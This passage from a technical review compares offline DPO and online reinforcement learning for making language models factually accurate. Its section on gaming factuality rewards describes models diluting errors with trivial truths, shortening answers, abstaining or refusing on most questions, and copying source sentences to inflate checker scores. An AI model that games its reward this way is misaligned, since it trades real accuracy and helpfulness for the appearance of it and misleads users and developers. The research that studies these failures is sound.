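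Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could reach that score by getting 57% right and abstaining on the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The comparison depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which is 1 here. With no penalty, Mythos 5.1 would be ahead, and with a penalty above 1, Mythos 5's lead would grow.

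A hallucination rate alone is harder to interpret. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reported that its rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. This could reflect better knowledge, more abstention or both. Abstention can contribute a lot, as Claude Mythos Preview's results on a deliberately hard test in 12 languages show. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of that model's system card from April 2026, it had the lowest error rate of the models tested, at 12.1%, but it answered that it was unsure 55.2% of the time, so it was right on at most a third of the questions.

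Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. A month later, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A reward for abstaining is meant to correct this behaviour, in which the model has some sign that it is unsure but answers anyway. It is unclear whether Anthropic used such a reward. Its card for Mythos 5.1 describes the later stages of training only in general terms, so one can't attribute the results to a particular reward or algorithm.

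## Long answers: offline DPO compared with online reinforcement learning

A long answer mixes dozens of high- and low-confidence claims, so feedback on it has to cover them all at once. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write long answers with offline DPO and, separately, with online reinforcement learning. They used VeriScore as the fact-checker for both.

Chen and colleagues trained online with GRPO, a variant of PPO without the value model. Much of what they found therefore carries over to PPO, but they made only one update on each batch of answers. When they computed that update, every token still had the probability it had when sampled, so the ratio in PPO's objective was 1 and clipping had no effect. This makes the experiment good evidence about online training with a factual reward, but weaker evidence about PPO itself.

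### Reasoning models and long answers

Chen and colleagues were concerned about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared two of these with similar models that answer directly, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers:

| Model | Reasons first? | Factual precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 55.0% | 30.7 |
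| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | no | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B | yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 but added even more unsupported ones, while R1 gave fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones than V3. GPT-4o, judging general quality, still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's to Qwen 2.5's 68% of the time. Training a model to score well with such a judge would do little to make it more accurate.

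Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects facts. The comparison can't confirm this because the models in each pair differ in other ways too. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a finding that SFT followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it.

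Later models show that reasoning need not come with more errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a thinking model, gpt-5-thinking, and a fast one, gpt-5-main. In real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, 4.5% of the thinking model's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% of the fast model's, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The thinking model also made more correct claims per answer, 7.2 compared with 5.9. Without browsing, o3, an older reasoning model, appears to have an error rate of 24.2% on biographies, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

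The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than how the model learned to reason. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found more hallucination in reasoning models, but giving one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning budget did not make it hallucinate more. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which uses controlled tasks instead of long answers, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time whether reasoning was off or set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, and most of the rise came from questions about causes.

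### One fact-checker, two kinds of training

Chen and colleagues first tried to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but the language model they used as a filter let through many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 write roughly 7,000 new questions, using WildChat prompts and questions from a factuality benchmark as examples. One of the new questions was how barriers against saltwater intrusion protect freshwater aquifers near the coast.

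SFT used about 3,000 questions. Given two handwritten examples of reasoning followed by an answer, the untrained model wrote ten responses to each question. The response with the highest precision became the SFT target. Without this stage, teaching the model the reasoning format through DPO was difficult.

Chen and colleagues used the other 4,000 questions for both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, they again sampled ten responses to each question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded ten percentage points and the responses differed in length by no more than about 10%. This left about 3,700 pairs. More precise answers tend to be shorter, and without the length rule DPO learned to write much shorter answers.

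GRPO sampled four responses to each question during training, so it needed a faster fact-checker than the original VeriScore, which works mostly in sequence and takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues sent all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor together, ran the web searches at the same time, and checked the claims in one batch. This cut the average time to under five seconds per answer. Checking GRPO's roughly 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one.

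The reward for a well-formed response is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's own, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the untrained Llama model, which writes its own answer first and then compares the two. A response that breaks the required format earns −1.

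The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and the reward depends heavily on their weights. In the earlier example, answer A had 10 of 10 claims supported and answer B had 28 of 30. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, B leads by only 0.004 before the judge's verdict, so the verdict determines which answer scores higher. Raising λ to 0.1 increases B's lead to 0.09, which nearly cancels the effect of a verdict for A.

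The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also rewards detail slightly. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 on the first term, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98. A model rewarded for "precision alone" can therefore still raise its score by adding true claims.

### The results

These are averages over the six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the untrained model.

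| Training | Feedback | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| SFT | precision | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO (main model) | precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
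| SFT, then GRPO | all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO was almost as precise as the main GRPO model overall, and more precise on three of the six benchmarks. The methods differed mainly in helpfulness. The judge preferred the untrained model's answers to DPO's on every benchmark, but preferred the main GRPO model's answers to the untrained model's on five of the six. The full reward has three parts, but λ was set to 0 for the main GRPO model, so it got no separate reward for detail.

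An answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrates the change. The untrained model dated the hospital's founding to 26 April 1738, put its emergency visits at over 170,000 a year, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of its psychiatrists. The GRPO model gave the founding year as 1736 and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city without giving a number. Its reasoning included the claim that the hospital's address should be correct because the model had verified it before, though the model could not look anything up. The reasoning text is therefore a poor guide to how the model reached a more accurate answer.

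The table also shows why a factual reward needs a check on relevance. Adding the detail reward to the precision reward produced the most precise answers but the lowest win rate. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker scores such an answer highly for both precision and detail, but the reader learns almost nothing about Wildes.

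All the precision figures come from automatic checks. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer, but checking 200 answers from each of the DPO and GRPO models would have cost only $1,600. They used different language models for VeriScore in training and in the final tests, which makes it less likely that the model merely exploited one checker's quirks. Both versions still extract claims and search Google in the same way, so training could favour claims that are easy to confirm by search.

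### Separating the algorithm from the objective

The main GRPO model's win rate is 16.6 points higher than DPO's, but DPO's preference pairs reflected only precision, while GRPO's reward also included the judge's verdict on relevance. In a closer comparison, the version of GRPO rewarded for precision alone has a win rate 5.7 points higher than DPO's. Adding the relevance reward accounts for the other 10.9 points.

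About two thirds of the difference in helpfulness therefore came with the change in objective. This is unsurprising, since the relevance reward measures almost the same thing as the win rate, but with a weaker judge. DPO could have used the same information if its pairs had been chosen by both precision and relevance, much as Lin and colleagues did with helpfulness in FLAME. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

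Even the remaining 6 points can't be credited to the algorithm alone. With well over a thousand test questions, a gap of that size is probably not an accident of which questions they chose, but the two runs differed in several ways:

- DPO saw one pair per question, chosen for its large gap in precision and its matched lengths. GRPO learned from all four of its answers, whatever their lengths.
- GRPO's precision term slightly favours longer answers, and DPO's pairs contain no such preference.
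- The responses in DPO's pairs apparently came from the untrained model with two examples in its prompt. DPO then trained the SFT model, which may write differently.
- GRPO used far more computing power.

Chen and colleagues also report only one setting for DPO, and Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

### Why fresh answers help

Training pairs are most useful when the rejected answers contain errors the model itself makes. Suppose a model dates Bellevue's founding to 1738 in 60% of its answers, to the correct 1736 in 10%, to 1750 in 1%, and to other years in the rest. In a training pair written by another model, 1736 is the preferred answer and 1750 the rejected one. DPO can reduce its loss a good deal by doubling the probability of 1736 to 20% and cutting that of 1750 to 0.1%. If the probabilities of all the other years, including 1738, shrink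 in proportion, the model still answers 1738 about 54% of the time. If the pairs were sampled from the model itself, 1738 would be the rejected answer in two thirds of them, so training would directly lower its probability.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. After DPO on answers from other sources, the model's most common hallucinations remained the same.

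Chen and colleagues took their pairs from the same base model, so the pairs would have included many of its usual errors at the start of training. But a fixed set of pairs can't cover how the model's answers change during training. Once the model stops generating 1738, it may start generating 1740, or pad its answer with true statements about hospitals in general.

DPO can train on fresh answers too. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the loss function from the freshness of the answers, using the same starting model and training software as the factuality experiment. For "semi-online" DPO, a copy of the model writes the answers, and the copy catches up with the trained model only every few steps. The table gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, with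 GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO with fresh answers did about as well as GRPO in mathematics and somewhat better on AlpacaEval. Answers ten steps old worked nearly as well as fresh ones. Answers a hundred steps old worked just as well in mathematics but made training unstable on general instructions. The study did not test factuality. If its results hold there too, online DPO with VeriScore labels would remove much of offline DPO's disadvantage. However, Wei and colleagues found that on short factual questions, repeated rounds of DPO helped for three rounds and then did harm.

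### The same reward for DPO and GRPO

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same rewards for DPO and GRPO on long answers. They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output. One reward was FActScore's precision. The other, a balanced reward, also counted how many facts from a checklist the answer covered. To make the checklist, they had the base model answer each question eight times and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. The checklist therefore contains only facts the model can already state.

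| Training | Reward | Precision, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact | Precision, Factory | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 76.0% | – | 28.6% | – |
| DPO | precision | 76.5% | 47.2% | 30.8% | 44.4% |
| GRPO | precision | 78.0% | 29.6% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| DPO | balanced | 77.9% | 56.9% | 31.2% | 52.4% |
| GRPO | balanced | 78.3% | 79.3% | 38.3% | 66.5% |

The choice of reward affected GRPO more than DPO. With the precision reward, GRPO made the model more precise but much less helpful, and with the balanced reward, it improved both measures more than DPO did. Online training therefore increases both the benefit of a good reward and the harm of a poor one. These results partly conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose precision-only GRPO model was more helpful than their DPO model. The reason may be the small bonus for detail in their precision term, or the difference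 in how the two teams built DPO's pairs.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first. Its precision on LongFact rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, and it covered far more of the expected facts. This suggests that online training can help even without reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained only models that reason, so their results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

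*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used PPO itself, again on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy splits its own answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative each one is. Each claim's reward for truth goes to the claim's last token. Over three test sets, the average FActScore was 63.9% before training, 64.5% after FactTune-style DPO, and 68.6% after PPO.

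Most of PPO's lead depended on feedback about which claims were wrong. When Wen and colleagues added up that feedback and gave PPO one reward for the whole answer, it scored 64.7%, practically the same as DPO. With one reward per sentence, it scored 66.9%. PPO can use feedback on individual claims directly because its advantages differ from token to token, whereas the GRPO used by Chen and colleagues gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The PPO model also answered fewer requests for biographies, 79% compared with 84% before training.

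A comparison from 2026 is less favourable to online training. *Only Say What You Know* used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward, following Chen and colleagues, as a baseline for its own SFT method. In that method, the model learns to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps. These are average VeriScores, which combine precision and detail, over five benchmarks:

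| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | SFT with reliability marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |

Reinforcement learning helped Llama, the model family on which Chen and colleagues had developed their method, but did little for the Qwen3 models, which could already reason. SFT did better on all four models, so online training is not always the best way to use a fact-checker. But SFT had extra help, because GPT-5 rewrote the training answers to leave out unreliable material.

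### What the online method costs

Chen and colleagues trained the DPO model on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. GRPO used 72 at once, four and a half times as many, with 32 for training, 8 for writing answers and 32 for the fact-checking models. Chen and colleagues don't report how long each run took, so the difference in total GPU time could be larger or smaller.

DPO required fact-checking 40,000 answers, ten for each of 4,000 questions, compared with about 16,000 for GRPO. But GRPO training has to wait while answers are scored, and every new run needs new scores.

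A reward that needs no web search can be computed faster. Li and colleagues prepared their checklists and a small model for judging claims in advance, which took about 20 hours. Computing the factual reward then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

The cost is harder to avoid when the model itself has to search. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains web research agents with offline DPO because each new attempt at a task is expensive. It used about 21,000 pairs of recorded attempts. A language model scored each attempt for factual correctness, logic and overall quality.

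## How models game rewards for factuality

A model can raise its factuality score without becoming more accurate or useful, which researchers call reward hacking. With PPO and GRPO, the model can learn such shortcuts from the answers it samples during training, whereas with offline DPO it learns whatever shortcuts separate the preferred from the rejected answers in its training pairs.

The online experiments in this section used GRPO, but PPO would face much the same incentives.

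### Diluting the errors

Factual precision is easy to game because it is a ratio. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 90%, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 95% without removing the error. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports this problem with a penalty based on the share of hallucinated claims, and addresses it by giving low-value claims less weight. For every method that gave long answers, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of those answers. The GRPO reward they studied rose with the number of such claims, because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

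*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* removes this incentive with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer earns 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so adding another true statement can't raise the score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that sparse rewards give a model fewer ways to exploit them, and that every added reward term creates a new one.

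The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on real user prompts. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Feedback | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| SFT | VeriScore precision | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | VeriScore precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
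| GRPO | judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO | binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

With the VeriScore reward, the model became more accurate but wrote vaguer answers, and its win rate fell by 12.5 points. The binary reward increased accuracy more without lowering the win rate.

The comparison may overstate the binary reward's advantage. The VeriScore baseline apparently lacked the relevance term that Chen and colleagues needed to keep their model helpful. The researchers also say they stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test, yet the VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval. If they applied the rule only to the binary runs, part of the advantage comes from choosing a good checkpoint.

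Making a score binary is not enough by itself. When any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 earned a reward of 1, the model still became less helpful. When the checker instead rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. The successful version judged the answer as a whole and gave no partial credit.

### The price of all or nothing

The binary reward gives an answer with one error in 50 claims the same score as an answer with 50 errors. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 50 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims 82% of the time. The model can therefore more than double its average reward by making 10 claims instead of 50, even if its accuracy per claim stays the same.

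The KL penalty is meant to prevent this. All error-free answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy gives them in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model gives 50 claims in 90% of its answers and 10 claims in the rest, keeping only the error-free answers raises the share of short ones from 10% to only 20%. However, a policy that gives only short error-free answers scores almost as well, because with β at 0.001 its KL penalty is about 0.0016 higher than the optimal policy's, which is negligible next to a reward of 1.

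In the experiments, a model trained with β at 0.001 also learned to give short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter run nevertheless used 0.001, so the right value seems to depend on the model. In that run, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the model mostly left out errors, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

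On short questions, the model depends on the KL penalty even more. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so the reward alone never favours answering unless the model is certain. *KARL* found that similar rewards often lead models to abstain on every question. Here, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's trivia questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

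*Only Say What You Know* later trained five models with the binary reward as a baseline and found much weaker results, with average precision changing by between −1.8 and +2.4 points. On biographies, Qwen3 8B's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original researchers reported that unsupported claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Differences in training settings or grading could explain the gap, but the method evidently doesn't work equally well everywhere.

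The original researchers did not try DPO with binary labels because, for many prompts, all the sampled answers earned the same score, which left no preference pair to train on. The remaining pairs would probably teach the model to write shorter answers. In the example with 98% accuracy, if one answer has 10 claims, the other has 50, and exactly one of the two answers is error-free, it is the shorter one 89% of the time. The effect on length is an inference here, but Chen and colleagues found that DPO shortened answers when they didn't match the lengths of the answers in each pair.

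The DPO baseline in the table used graded labels and pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10%. It improved accuracy much less than GRPO did with VeriScore, but lost only 1.7 points on AlpacaEval. This fits the idea that offline training exploits a flawed score less because it optimises the score less, although matching the lengths also removed one shortcut to a higher score.

### Listing what an answer should contain

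In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, G, which is 1 only if a judge finds no unsupported sentence in the answer. The model gets no reward if there is even one statement the judge can't verify. In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers added a penalty for very short answers, but the model still learned to say less.

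Their remedy is a rubric, a list of the information that a good answer to each question should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of required and optional points, and a third model merged the two. The coverage score, C, is

- 0.8 × the share of required points covered, if any are missing
- 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered, once all the required ones are there

The full reward is

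reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × J

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. They trained two models with GRPO and compared this reward with simpler ones. "Supported" in the table is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "claims" is the number of factual sentences per answer:

| Reward | Qwen3 4B: supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: supported | Coverage | Claims |
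|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| G only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| G, detail and J | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| G and C | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| G, C and J | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |
| C only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |

Rewarding support alone made answers better supported but less complete, and rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. A general bonus for detail did little for coverage, since any supported sentence earns it. The full reward improved both support and coverage in both models, but support improved much less than when it was rewarded alone.

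The full reward still favours caution. An error-free answer that covers one of five required points scores 0.56 before J, while a complete answer with one error scores 0.40. But almost 80% of the untrained models' answers contained an unsupported sentence, and G gives all of those 0. The coverage score still distinguishes between them, so a model can raise its reward by adding missing points as well as by cutting text.

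Training for support alone (G) also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with facts. On creative-writing prompts, Qwen3 4B's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with G alone, but rose to 29.2% with the full reward.

The largest gains came on questions with a document to consult. The averages hide a drop in factuality when Qwen3 4B wrote biographies from memory, where the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% to zero with the full reward. The rubric taught the model to report a source more completely, but not to judge which recalled facts were reliable.

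Wang and colleagues did not test DPO. Pairs labelled by G would probably favour answers with little detail, for the same reason that pairs labelled by the binary reward would. Choosing pairs by the full reward should reduce that bias. Lin and colleagues took a similar approach, choosing pairs by a combined score for helpfulness and precision.

### Copying the sources

When a model answers from documents, the easiest way to produce a supported sentence is to copy one. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the documents. They showed that it can be rewritten as

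reward = a + ρ × (c − a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, c is the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and a is the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts. Before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of Qwen3.5 9B's copied sentences and 84.7% of its own on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. Raising ρ from 40% to 80% therefore lifts the reward from 0.89 to 0.94, although nothing the model writes itself has become more reliable.

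The researchers trained the model with this reward in several ways. In the table, an empty sentence is one the checker would accept based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences | Expected answers found |
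|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 43.8% |

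GRPO without a KL penalty produced 14-word answers that were mostly copied but nearly maximised the reward. Llama 3.1 8B learned to write even simpler sentences, such as "A film was made". Its answers received a reward of 99.8% but contained 0.5% of the expected information.

The usual defences limited copying but increased refusals. With a KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions. Bonuses can also increase hallucination, as *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found with customer-support agents. When the reward was based on the claims in its answers, an agent almost stopped consulting its knowledge base. A small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections corrected this and slightly reduced hallucination, but doubling the bonus raised the hallucination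 rate to 30.7%.

There is direct evidence that DPO learns the same shortcut. Copying rose from 38.8% to 53.4% with DPO, less than under GRPO without a KL penalty but more than under GRPO with one. The bias was already present in the samples before training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from each untrained model, the selected answers contained more copied text than average.

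Matching the two answers in each pair for copying and number of sentences reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One likely reason is that the checker also accepts close paraphrases more often than loose ones. It accepted 91% of the models' own sentences that most resembled a source sentence, compared with 75% of those that least resembled one. The preferred answers may therefore have stayed closer to the source even when they copied no more of it. These comparisons come from single runs, and the researchers trained only one model with DPO.

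Their own remedy rewards each sentence separately. A sentence scores 0 if it is copied, empty or unsupported, and otherwise up to 1, depending on the checker's confidence. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. The shared advantage did little to discourage copying. Among sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have made 72% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 76% of the well-supported ones that the model wrote itself.

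Across four models and five test sets, the new reward cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every case. Human annotators confirmed the gain on one test set, where they found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

A close paraphrase can pass the copying test, and the trained models answered some questions that the documents didn't cover, when they should have refused. Verbatim quotation isn't always a fault, since some users want it. DPO training could leave copied sentences out of the loss, as Mask-DPO does with misleading ones, but Pham and colleagues didn't try this.

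### Marking or dropping doubtful claims

A model that could tell which of its claims are doubtful could leave those out instead of shortening its answers indiscriminately. *Only Say What You Know* uses calibration-aware SFT to teach a model to mark unreliable steps in its reasoning and omit them from its answer. The method labels a training step reliable if a large enough share of its claims are supported by VeriScore's measure. Thresholds of 40% to 50% worked best, because lower ones let errors through and higher ones removed useful facts.

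Qwen3 8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, but its VeriScore recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. After a further stage, in which a larger trained model corrected the smaller one's output, recall rose to 76.8% and precision was 69.7%.

SFT has no reward to maximise, so this model could not search for the checker's mistakes, but it could still learn mistakes in the labels. VeriScore also graded the results, which would hide some of these mistakes. DPO on the same material would be riskier, though this is an inference because the researchers didn't use it. If the rewritten answers were preferred and the originals rejected, the model could learn to favour short answers, since length would separate the two groups well. The trained Qwen3 models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter.

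Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model list its claims with a confidence score for each, so that a user can choose how much doubt to accept. Their reward for accuracy is

reward = sum over claims of (z − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 60%. A trivial truth still earns 0.4, so any answer that fails tests of relevance, verifiability and consistency with the model's reasoning earns −1 instead.

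They also tried to train accuracy and confidence together, by adding 1 − (z − p)² for each claim, where p is the stated confidence. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. The formula penalizes overconfidence only slightly. If 84% of the model's claims are correct, stating 100% confidence every time earns 0.03 less per claim than stating 84%. The formula also has a loophole, because a false claim stated with zero confidence earns +0.4.

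DPO was better at separating true claims from false ones. Liu and Wang had another model correct the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them while leaving the claims unchanged, then used the corrected version as the preferred answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench. Separation is the chance that a true claim gets a higher confidence score than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

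| Training | Correct claims | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| before this stage | 78.1% | 0.605 | 0.157 |
| GRPO for accuracy and confidence | 83.9% | 0.621 | 0.143 |
| GRPO for confidence | 78.5% | 0.602 | 0.136 |
| DPO for confidence | 82.5% | 0.648 | 0.159 |
| DPO for confidence, then GRPO for accuracy | 84.4% | 0.667 | 0.136 |

DPO alone taught the model to rank its claims better, but it did not reduce the calibration error, so the percentages the model stated were no more accurate. The final GRPO stage improved both the ranking and the percentages. Its reward applied only to the words of the claims so that it wouldn't directly change the confidence scores.

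GRPO probably struggled with confidence because the answers it compares contain different claims, and differences in accuracy outweigh differences in confidence. The two answers in each DPO pair make the same claims, so the model can't reduce its loss by choosing easier ones. It could still learn the writing style of the model that corrected the reasoning, a possibility Liu and Wang did not test separately.

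## Does optimising a single objective limit factual reliability?

One explanation for factual errors after PPO or DPO is that both methods optimise a single objective. The argument has four steps:

1. PPO and DPO each maximise one number per answer.
2. That number comes from judges' overall preferences.
3. Overall preferences give too little weight to truth.
4. Optimisation widens the gap between what judges prefer and what is true.

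*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, argues more generally that if one reward stands for several conflicting goals, training favours the goals that are easiest to optimise at the expense of the others.

PPO and DPO each maximise a single objective, but the developer chooses whether that objective is overall preference. FactTune, for example, trained DPO on labels from FActScore. The argument that a single objective limits factual reliability therefore applies only to training on general preferences, and its strength depends on how much those preferences undervalue truth.

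### What human raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Other people rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. False claims and misrepresenting information in the prompt lowered it much less.

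Raters may care about false claims but fail to notice them. In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or assertively, and the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. This table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
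| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, although they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained on these crowdworkers' factuality marks would therefore tend to favour an assertive style, and giving its score more weight would push the language model further towards that style. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but the gap between their error counts and the crowdworkers' is large.

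Assertive texts also got higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. This fits the idea that optimisation widens the gap between preference and truth, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model that also differs from the others in other ways.

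In theory, optimisation can widen or narrow the gap. In the example about Australia's capital, the same optimisation made the right answer less likely with a misled judge and more likely with an accurate one. Preferences that undervalue truth can therefore still make a model more truthful if they usually favour true answers. InstructGPT improved greatly on TruthfulQA, whereas training on FLAME's helpfulness pairs added errors to biographies.

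### Can one number represent every trade-off?

If general preferences undervalue truth, a developer can add factuality to the reward:

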